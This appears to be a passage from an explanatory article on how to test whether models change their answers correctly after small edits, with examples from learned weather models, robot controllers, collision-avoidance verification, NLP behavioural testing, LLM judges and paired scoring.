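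The limit applies to fast-changing weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) points out that influences that change more slowly, such as sea temperature, stay predictable for longer.

### Tiny changes to a learned weather model

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. The reference was ICON, a conventional model that solves physical equations. The finest version of ICON used a grid spacing of 2.5 km, small enough to simulate storm clouds directly.

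They started both models from the weather of 26 June 2021 and ran several forecasts with slightly different starting states. In one set, the differences matched the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and in the other they were 0.1% of that size. The main measure was the variance of the wind across forecasts. Variance grows with the square of the difference, so a hundredfold increase in variance means a tenfold increase in the wind difference.

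With full-sized differences, the two models behaved similarly. The variance grew at a rate of 1.7 per day in ICON and, after a dip on the first day, 2.2 per day in Pangu. A rate of 1.7 multiplies the variance by about 5.5 each day and the typical wind difference by about 2.3.

When the initial wind differences were a thousandth of today's uncertainty, the variance in the finest ICON runs rose about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, so the differences reached roughly a third of that uncertainty. In Pangu, the variance rose only 3.1-fold in three days. By then it was five orders of magnitude below ICON's, which makes Pangu's wind differences about 300 times too small.

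Pangu's forecasts were nevertheless as accurate as ICON's. Three days ahead, the typical error in the west–east wind was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second in every experiment, and Pangu's was the lowest by a small margin.

A single starting date is limited evidence, but *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) covers three months of forecasts and also found that Pangu strongly damps random perturbations in its first step. Pangu doesn't damp all perturbations, since it responded realistically to four standard kinds of local disturbance in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023).

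### Fast growth for the wrong reason

In a larger study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six learned models, running some of them on both GPUs and CPUs. They reduced the starting differences from 100% to 0.1% of current uncertainty to see whether the forecast horizon stopped growing.

| Model | Early growth of tiny differences | Forecasting limit it implies |
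|---|---|---|
| ICON | Very fast, mostly where it rains | 12–13 days |
| Pangu and Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPUs | Slow, or a slight decrease | None |
| GraphCast on GPUs | Fast, from numerical noise | About 15 days |
| GraphCast on CPUs; NeuralGCM on GPUs | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| FourCastNet and GenCast on GPUs | Slightly faster than normal, from numerical noise | Unclear |

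GPUs often run these models at reduced precision, and the resulting rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences being tested. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when the models ran on CPUs. The rounding noise also spread evenly over the map instead of starting in areas of rain.

GraphCast would pass a test that checked only whether a tiny edit had a large effect. The output also has to change in the right way, as with change alignment in the legal cases. A useful control is to run the model several times from exactly the same starting state, since any difference between those runs must come from the computation. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Pangu in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* and found no difference.

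### Why an accurate model can respond too weakly

Pangu's training data are estimates of past weather, with errors about as large as the full-sized differences between starting states, so they contain almost no information about the effects of differences a thousand times smaller. Selz and Craig argue that a network trained to minimise its average error will therefore learn the average result of all the starting states that fit the data.

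Suppose the wind at some place in ten days will be either +10 or −10 metres per second, with equal probability, and the available measurements can't determine which. The table scores three forecasts by squared error and by the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which measures how well a whole distribution fits the outcome:

CRPS = average |forecast − outcome| − ½ × average |forecast − another forecast|

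Here the forecasts are random draws from the predicted distribution, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100 | 10 |
| A guess of +10 or −10 | 200 | 10 |
| 50% chance of each | 100, using its mean of 0 | 5 |

Squared error favours 0 over a realistic guess, although a wind of 0 never occurs. The output of a model that always predicts 0 also doesn't change when the starting state changes slightly. CRPS favours the forecast that gives both outcomes their correct probabilities.

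The correct response to a tiny edit also depends on whether the question is about a single trajectory or the distribution of outcomes. If forecasters knew the starting state exactly, the edit would eventually change the weather they should predict. But their uncertainty about the starting state is a thousand times larger than the edit, so the *probability* of a storm in two weeks should barely move.

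Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the lack of a butterfly effect more to missing detail in the training data. They trained 12 networks of identical design on versions of a simple simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well but showed no butterfly effect. In a network trained on every variable at every time step, small perturbations grew rapidly, much as in the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

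They found a similar trade-off in Pangu, which comes in versions with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, but tiny differences grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, the differences grew fast, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that fast growth may be instability, because the 1-hour version produced fine-scale variation that the training data barely contain.

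Hassanzadeh and colleagues' stronger evidence against the averaging explanation is that GenCast, which generates varied outcomes instead of an average, also lacks the effect. They also cite the fact that all 12 networks minimised squared error. This is weaker evidence because a network given the complete state of a deterministic system has only one possible next state to predict, so the average outcome is the same as the actual one.

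### Models trained to produce distributions

Perturbing the inputs of an ordinary learned model to get a range of forecasts takes little compute, but *Probabilistic Emulation of a Global Climate Model with Spherical DYffusion* (2024) notes that the range is often too narrow. Newer models use random numbers to generate many outcomes from the same starting state. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared 50 forecasts from each of four such models with the 50 forecasts of IFS-ENS, a leading physics-based forecasting system.

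At scales of 4,000 km and above, the spread grew realistically in all four models. Chen and colleagues also report that the models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale differences. At about 400 km, their evidence is clear only for NeuralGCM-ENS, which began with less than a tenth of the reference's variance and didn't catch up. The other three models, like IFS-ENS, began close to the maximum, so their spread had little room to grow.

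Random numbers create the spread in these models, so the test doesn't measure how the models respond to a tiny change in input. Selz and Craig measured that response in GenCast by keeping its random numbers fixed, and found only the weak, noisy growth in the table above.

Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, which start with much larger errors. The missing effect matters more when researchers use a learned model to find out how far ahead anyone could forecast. Selz and Craig cite work by Vonich and Hakim as an alternative view, and *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) puts the horizon well past ICON's 12–13 days. A model that damps small errors would tend to exaggerate that horizon. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) adjusts GraphCast's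 starting states over periods of up to 32 days. It limits its conclusions to large weather systems because the version of GraphCast it uses can't represent smaller ones.

ICON is also a model, and its results depend on the grid. After three days, its 20 km version had about a quarter of the variance of its 2.5 km version. That fourfold gap is far too small to explain Pangu's 100,000-fold shortfall. But both versions of ICON use much of the same physics, so they could share an error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that a learned model isn't wrong just because it disagrees with a numerical one.

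### Passing an obstacle on the left or right

A controller chooses an action based on the current state, and the best action can change abruptly even when the state changes smoothly. Suppose a robot is heading for a wall 2 m wide, and x is its distance in metres to the right of the wall's centre line. Passing on the left requires moving 1 + x metres sideways, and passing on the right requires 1 − x.

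| Robot's position | Sideways distance, left | Sideways distance, right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm left of centre | 0.9 m | 1.1 m | Left |
| At the centre | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | Either |
| 10 cm right of centre | 1.1 m | 0.9 m | Right |

The length of the shortest detour changes continuously, but its direction switches at the centre. Unlike the museum's age limit, the exact switching point hardly matters, because choosing the wrong side 10 cm from the centre adds only 20 cm to the route. It is therefore fairer to score how much distance the chosen action adds than to check whether it matches the best one. Averaging left and right is the disastrous choice, because it sends the robot into the wall.

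Learned controllers do make this mistake. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle, and half of its 100 training demonstrations went left while the other half went right. A network trained to imitate these demonstrations, a method called behaviour cloning, pushed the block straight into the obstacle.

*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018) reports a similar failure with a simulated quadcopter. As the starting position shifted, the best route jumped from above an obstacle to below it, and a single network predicted a route that violated the safety constraint. A *mixture of experts*, which assigns different regions to different networks, reproduced the jump. Its route still grazed the obstacle, so the paper recommends a safety margin or a separate collision-avoidance system.

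Another solution is to learn the distribution of good actions and draw one from it, much as an ensemble forecast does. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) learns both ways round a block and commits to one in each run. A robot that keeps changing sides near the centre may make little progress, so the correct action can depend on what the robot has already started to do as well as on where it is.

A controller can also move smoothly but choose its route poorly. *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026) compares methods for moving around obstacles. Two methods moved smoothly but failed to learn several distinct routes, while others found more routes but moved jerkily. The paper reports that its own method did well on both smoothness and variety of routes. This is possible because a smooth path over time doesn't require the choice of path to vary smoothly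 with the starting position.

Abrupt changes in the correct action remain difficult to learn. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) tested methods on a task in which nearby states could require opposite actions. Its own method, which uses similar states from the training data, succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 25% for behaviour cloning.

### Robustness checks for collision avoidance

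Katz and colleagues (2017) introduced *Reluplex*, a solver that can prove properties of neural networks, and tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks are built from units that output their input or zero, whichever is larger. Reluplex handles the linear parts of the calculation first and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to (*DeepSafe*, 2017).

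A *local robustness* check tests whether a network gives the same advice for every input within a distance δ of a chosen one. The solver either proves that it does or finds a counterexample. A counterexample may be an error or a correct switch, depending on where the advice should change.

A simplified network should turn the aircraft right if another aircraft is to its left, and left if the other is to its right. The correct advice switches when the other aircraft is dead ahead, at 0°. With δ set at 2°, a check centred on 5° covers bearings from 3° to 7°, and any change of advice in that range is a fault. The same check centred on 1° covers −1° to 3°, so a correct network must fail it. If the solver proves that the advice stays the same throughout that range, the network is over-invariant.

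A better property for this region would list the acceptable actions. Close to 0°, either turn may be safe while flying straight on is not. A tester could use the solver to prove that the network always recommends a turn, without requiring the same turn everywhere. The proof would cover only the network's advice, not whether the turn avoids a collision, which depends on how the aircraft move.

Simulation can help with that question because a tester can run both turns from exactly the same state and compare the results. The comparison becomes unreliable near a switching point, where the difference between the results shrinks to zero. In the example of the robot and the wall, the two routes differ in length by 2|x|. If the simulator can be wrong about that difference by 10 cm, it can't reliably identify the shorter route when the robot is within 5 cm of the centre, though it can still show whether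 the robot hits the wall.

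## Deciding which edits should change the answer, and scoring the result

Every oracle has cases it can't settle, as a simulator does near a switching point, and some oracles cost far more to use than others. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of checking whether a model's explanation of an image fits the image. Paying three people $12 an hour for a minute each costs $0.60, while using GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.017. Making and testing a new molecule costs far more than either.

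| What determines the new answer | Cost of each new answer | Where it goes wrong | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated expectation, such as "a typo changes nothing" | Almost nothing | The tester overlooks a case in which the edit matters | Typos, names, formatting |
| A panel of people | Under a dollar for a quick look, much more for specialists | People disagree, hurry, or can't see the decisive fact | Images, tone, everyday language |
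| A knowledge base | Almost nothing once it exists | Entries are missing, outdated or too simple | Symptoms of known diseases, ingredients |
| A solver | Little computing, after experts have formalised the rules | The formal version differs from the text or the real rule | Logic puzzles, sentencing ranges, expense claims |
| A measurement | An experiment | Noise, and a bias towards cases that people chose to measure | Molecules, proteins |
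| A simulation | Computing time | Approximations, especially near a switching point | Weather, robots |
| A model judge | A few cents or less | It misses small but decisive facts, and may share the tested model's errors | Discarding obvious failures |

A tester can combine these methods, for instance by using a model judge to discard obvious failures and paying people to check a sample of the rest.

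### Stating the expectation as a relation

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how a program's outputs for two related inputs should compare. It is useful when nobody knows the correct output for either input. Someone testing a route planner may not know the shortest route across a city, but they know that closing a road can't make it shorter. As *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out, this kind of test checks whether the two outputs satisfy the relation, not whether either output is correct.

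A tester could write three relations for the museum question:

- Changing the visitor's name leaves the answer the same.
- Making the visitor older never changes "pays" to "free".
- Raising the visitor's age from 17 to 18 changes "free" to "pays".

A program that always prints "no" satisfies the relations about names and about getting older. It breaks only the relation about turning 18, which a tester can't write without knowing the entry rule.

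*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which applies this idea to language models. The ISO/IEC draft uses CheckList for its examples. In an *invariance test*, the tester makes an edit that preserves the label and expects the same prediction. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester expects the label to change in a certain way.

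Some directional tests are lenient. If a tester adds "You are lame." to a message to an airline, the predicted sentiment shouldn't become more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 34.6% of these tests in 2019, and Amazon's failed 5.0%. But a model fails only if the score rises by more than 0.1, so a model that gives every message the same score passes every test.

A stricter version specifies what the new label should be. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. Both had an ordinary accuracy of about 91%. Replacing a person's name in both questions should have left the answer unchanged, but BERT failed 11.8% of these tests and RoBERTa failed 9.4%. When the name was replaced in only one question, the questions were no longer duplicates, and the failure rates were 35.1% and 30.1%. Over-invariance was therefore about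 three times as common as over-sensitivity for the same kind of edit.

The stated expectation can also be wrong. In another test, RoBERTa rewrote most of a question, keeping only its first word and the names, and the expected label was "not duplicates". RoBERTa might occasionally produce a paraphrase, and the test would mark a correct prediction of "duplicates" as a failure.

### What a causal graph can settle

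Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, used causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to work out what an invariance requirement implies. They write Z for information that shouldn't influence a prediction, and X(z) for the text that would exist if Z had the value z and all else were equal. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

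f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with exceptions allowed only where they have probability zero. The analyst chooses Z, and the graph then shows what the choice implies.

Suppose a model predicts a film review's star rating from its text, and Z is the film's genre. The writer's opinion causes the text, and genre also affects it, for example through the actors mentioned. The graph has no arrow from genre to rating, so replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" should not change the predicted rating.

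Now suppose a model predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Here the text causes the label. Enthusiastic reviewers may write in more detail, and readers may find the detail helpful, so sentiment can affect the correct answer through the text. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" doesn't change the amount of detail, but X(z′) is the whole review that an unhappy customer would have written, and may have less detail. An invariant model would have to ignore the extra detail due to enthusiasm, even though it makes the review more helpful.

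Nobody can observe the same customer writing both reviews, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that analysts can check on ordinary data. For film reviews with the same true rating, the predictions must have the same distribution whatever the genre. Predictions can still differ between genres overall, because one genre may have better true ratings. For helpfulness, the predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall, provided the way the data were selected doesn't link sentiment to votes. Fairness researchers call these conditions equalised odds and demographic parity. The two are generally incompatible, so an analyst who is wrong about whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text may enforce the wrong one.

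Meeting the right condition doesn't prove invariance. Suppose half of a model's predictions are 3 stars and half are 4, and changing the actor's name turns every 3 into a 4 and every 4 into a 3. The distribution stays the same even though every prediction changes.

The graph also can't determine whether a model should be allowed to use genre. Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst because it depends on the application. The graph makes the judgement easier to criticise, since someone who disagrees can point to a particular arrow.

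### How often the expected answers are wrong

In many early attacks on text classifiers, researchers replaced words with synonyms until the prediction changed, and counted the change as the model's mistake. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate whether the edits from two such attacks preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, both below their proposed minimum of 4. One edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the edited text negative.

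The edits also introduced grammatical errors 38% of the time. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on meaning and grammar, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Strict limits also exclude some good edits, so the drop doesn't mean that three quarters of the original successes were invalid.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks and had five people label the results. At least four of the five chose the original label for only about 10% of the edited texts. The other 90% include texts on which the annotators disagreed, so the correct answer may not have changed in all of them.

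Attacks are especially likely to collect bad edits because they keep only edits that change a model's output. Suppose 10 of 100 edits accidentally change the correct answer, and a good model changes its output for 9 of those and for 5 of the other 90. The attacker keeps these 14 edits, but the model was right to change its output for 9 of them, or 64%. If a better model changes its output for the same 9 but for only one of the other 90, the share rises to 90%.

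Asking people whether the meaning stayed the same can also give the wrong label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct answer. Replacing Maya with Tom in the museum question changes the meaning but not the correct answer. Asking people to answer each version separately is safer.

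By 2026, language models were doing much of this checking. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) needed edits that change one property of a text but not another, such as a restaurant review's opinion of the food but not of the service. Klein used an edit only if two judge models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, both accepted it. People had already labelled the restaurant reviews, so Klein could check the judges on 529 edits. The counts in the last column were calculated from the published percentages.

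| According to the human labels | Edits | Accepted by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| The edit worked | 440 | About 220 (50%) |
| The edit failed | 89 | About 14 (16%) |
| Total | 529 | About 234, of which 94% worked |

Requiring both judges to agree cut the share of failed edits from 17% to 6%, but discarded half of the good edits. Some of those may have deserved rejection, because the judges also looked for awkward wording and for changes that the human labels don't cover.

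The 6% error rate depends on how many edits fail. If half of 100 edits had failed, the same judges would accept 25 good edits and 8 failed ones, so 24% of the accepted edits would be failures. A tester therefore can't assume the rate will be the same for another set of edits.

Klein also inserted known errors into accepted edits of product reviews and biographies. The two judges together accepted fewer than 10% of reversed opinions but 52% to 88% of changes to a minor fact. The acceptance rule is designed to tolerate minor changes, which is reasonable when the question is whether a review is positive. But a change to Maya's age, or 10 grams instead of 9 in a drug case, could easily count as minor, so a judge following such a rule may pass many of the edits that matter most.

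Other checks suggest that the judges' verdicts are less reliable than a single error rate implies. When Klein showed the judges accepted edits again in a new order, they accepted only 86% to 94% of them. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read a sample of accepted edits that added or removed a negation, and rated 12% to 22% of them wrong. These two models agreed on only 73% of the product-review edits, so their figures are also uncertain.

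*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM service with 68 kinds of edit, most of which should preserve meaning. Llama-3.3-70B compared 313 pairs of original and edited texts and labeled the meaning as the same for all formatting edits and 74% of word-level edits. The share labeled the same averaged 67% across the kinds of edit that should preserve meaning and 15% across those that change the content.

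The judge clearly distinguished the two groups, but Tran didn't compare its verdicts with human judgments, and all the pairs came from six texts. In one published example, "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge classified the meaning as the same. The paper prints only the opening words, but "Paris" is unlikely to answer both questions.

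A newer judge can still look better than it is. In a sample of 300 explanations of images, people accepted 271. GPT-6 Astra accepted 247, and people also accepted 238 of those, or 96.4%. But a judge that accepted every explanation would have scored 90.3% on the same measure. Astra rejected 20 of the 29 explanations that people rejected, along with 33 that people accepted. Expert review also leaves some doubt, since the physicians who checked MedEinst's pairs judged about 4% of them invalid.

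### Scoring both kinds of edit together

Suppose a museum has three ticket prices: free, half price and full price. Each test item has an original question, a control edit that leaves the price the same and a decisive edit that changes it. The table compares four programs that all answer the original questions correctly.

| Program | Right after the control edit | Any change after the decisive edit | Right after the decisive edit | Right after both |
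|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always switches to another price at random | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Switches at random half of the time | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Applies the entry rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An invariance test uses only the column for control edits, so the program that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. If any change counts as correct after a decisive edit, as in the change-alignment formula for legal cases, the program that always switches gets a perfect score. Requiring the correct new answer lowers that program's score to 50%. But if there were only two possible answers, switching away from a correct old answer would always give the correct new one, so only the control edits would reveal the problem.

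Averaging the scores on the two kinds of edit doesn't solve the problem either, since the program that never changes its answer would get 50%. If the score pooled all the edits and 95% of them were controls, the same program would get 95%. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) faced a similar problem in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, where they asked models to predict whether an edit would change their own answers. If only 5% of edits do, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time, so the paper reports how far each model beats a constant guess of that kind.

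A fairer measure, which the HOLogicBench study also used, is the *paired score*:

paired score = (items with the original, the control edit and the decisive edit all answered correctly) / (all items)

The paired score is strict because a model must get every version of an item right. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of three versions and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. A fourth version would lower this to 66%, so testers should compare paired scores only between tests with the same number of versions per item.

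Testers also need separate error rates to know what went wrong. Among items the model originally answered correctly, they should report how often it failed the control edit, how often it kept its old answer after the decisive edit, and how often it gave a different wrong answer.

Comparing answers item by item also reveals changes that don't show up in average accuracy. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", barely changed any model's overall accuracy, although about 50 of each model's answers changed.

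### What control edits revealed about visual persuasion

Lee and colleagues' main experiments show that results can be misleading without control edits. They asked models to judge whether an image was persuasive, for example as an advertisement for making coffee at home, and to explain their verdicts. To test whether the cited evidence affected the verdict, they had GPT-5 turn each explanation into an instruction to weaken that evidence, which an image editor carried out. The model then judged the edited image, and any drop in its confidence in the original verdict counted as a response.

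On average, the models responded to 66.7% of these targeted edits, which suggests that they usually relied on the evidence they cited. But they also responded to 46.1% of random edits and 49.1% of visible edits meant to leave persuasiveness unchanged. Almost any edit can move a model's confidence up or down, so we would expect a model that ignores the cited evidence to score around 50%.

Two of the 12 model setups show how control edits can change a comparison.

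| | Targeted edits | Random edits | Irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompted to explain before answering | 63.5% | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| LLaVA, trained on written explanations | 57.1% | 36.8% | 41.2% |
| Average of all 12 setups | 66.7% | 46.1% | 49.1% |

Gemma responded to more of the targeted edits than LLaVA did, but its response rate was only 6 to 9 points higher for those edits than for the controls. LLaVA's was 16 to 20 points higher, which is better evidence that the cited features mattered.

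Even a perfect model would score below 100% on the targeted edits, because some of them didn't change persuasiveness as intended. Three people compared the original and edited images, and for 74.9% of the edits, a majority agreed that persuasiveness had shifted in the intended direction. If a perfect model responded to all of those edits and to 48% of the rest, which is about how often models respond to the controls, it would score about 87%. On this rough estimate, the average score of 66.7% is about halfway between the scores for ignoring the evidence and for always responding to it.

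Control edits should also match the decisive edits in size and position. Klein's controls replaced neutral words with synonyms and barely changed the scores. But in the restaurant reviews, the controls were smaller than the human-written edits, so part of the difference in response may come from edit size.

### Wrong labels and random answers

If 6% of the decisive edits don't really change the answer, a perfect model scores 94% and appears over-invariant on the rest. The table shows the effect on 1,000 edits, assuming that the model's real mistakes never match a wrong label.

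| Model's true accuracy | Accuracy according to the labels | Share of marked errors that were correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.4% | 8% |
| 90% | 84.6% | 35% |
| 98% | 92.1% | 75% |

The model with 90% accuracy gets 846 of the 940 correctly labelled edits right. It also answers 54 of the 60 mislabelled edits correctly, but these answers are marked as errors, out of 154 marked errors in total.

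Wrong labels do little harm when models are weak. As models improve, wrong labels account for more of the remaining errors, and a small difference between two strong models may mean nothing. With 6% of the labels wrong here, a score above 94% would be a bad sign, because the model would have to match some of the wrong labels. This could happen if the tested model and the judge tend to make the same mistakes. If 6% of the control edits also had wrong labels, independently of the others, a perfect model's paired score would be about 88%.

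Randomness in a model's answers can look like a response to the edit when a tester runs each version only once, much as assay noise can make two equally potent molecules look like an activity cliff. If a model gives one answer to a question 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, two runs on exactly the same text will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues therefore run each version several times and compare the most common answers. For a question with two possible answers, the table shows how often the most common answer would differ between two sets of runs on the same unedited text.

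| How often the model gives its usual answer | Two single runs disagree | The most common answers in two sets of five disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% |

Repeated runs help a lot when a model has a clear preference, but hardly at all when it is nearly undecided. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a short program five times and used an explicit loop twice. After an edit to the prompt, it used a loop all five times. If its true rate was still 40%, this would happen only 1% of the time, so the edit probably had an effect. But at that rate, most of the five unedited runs would have used a loop 32% of the time, and a test that compares the most common answers would then have reported no change. Comparing the rates is more informative in close cases like this.

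### The procedure on a new task

Suppose a restaurant wants to test an assistant that reads a recipe and tells a guest with a peanut allergy whether the dish is safe. The assistant can answer "safe", "not safe" or "ask the kitchen".

1. Write down what determines the answer before running any model. Here it is an ingredient table, with the rule that a dish is unsafe if any ingredient contains peanut protein. If the table can't settle the matter, for example because a sauce has no ingredient list, the correct answer is "ask the kitchen".

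2. Write a decisive edit and a matching control edit for each recipe. Replacing sunflower oil with cold-pressed peanut oil should change "safe" to "not safe", while replacing it with rapeseed oil should change nothing. Include recipes in which the edit removes the only peanut ingredient, so that an assistant can't pass by becoming more cautious after every decisive edit.

3. Look up the answer for every edited recipe. If the noodles already come with peanut sauce, changing the oil doesn't change the answer, so that edit isn't decisive.

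4. Have people check a random sample. They should answer the question for each version without knowing which one is the original or what the assistant said. If 12 of 200 labels turn out to be wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 10%. If none of 100 is wrong, it could still be as high as 3%.

5. When experts disagree, find out whether the recipe leaves something out. Highly refined peanut oil contains very little protein, so two allergists might disagree about "peanut oil" but agree once the recipe says "cold-pressed". If they still disagree, leave the item out of the paired score and report how many items you removed. A cutoff like the 70% agreement rule for altered digits is one way to decide which items to remove, but choose it before seeing the model's results.

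6. When several answers are right, define the set of acceptable answers for each version. Suppose the assistant also suggests replacements for butter, and both olive oil and peanut butter would do in a particular recipe. If the guest then mentions a peanut allergy, peanut butter is no longer acceptable but olive oil still is. An assistant that first suggested olive oil can correctly repeat it, so the edit is decisive only for one that suggested peanut butter.

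7. Run every version several times with the same settings, and run the original as a second, separate set. Any difference between the two sets of original runs is noise.

8. Calculate the paired score and the separate error rates, then read the failures.

Suppose the assistant gets these results on 200 recipes, and no recipe fails in more than one way:

| Result | Recipes |
|---|---|
| Wrong on the original | 20 |
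| Right on the original, wrong after the control edit | 20 |
| Right on the original, kept the old answer after the decisive edit | 25 |
| Right on the original, gave another wrong answer after the decisive edit | 5 |
| Right on all three versions | 130 |

The paired score is 130/200, or 65%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The assistant was over-sensitive on 11% of the 180 recipes it got right at first, and over-invariant on 14%. If its most common answer differed between the two sets of original runs for only 4 of the 180, noise explains little of either rate. If 6% of the decisive edits have wrong labels, though, about 11 of the 25 apparent cases of over-invariance could be the tester's mistakes. An expert should therefore read all 25 before the restaurant relies on the 14% rate.
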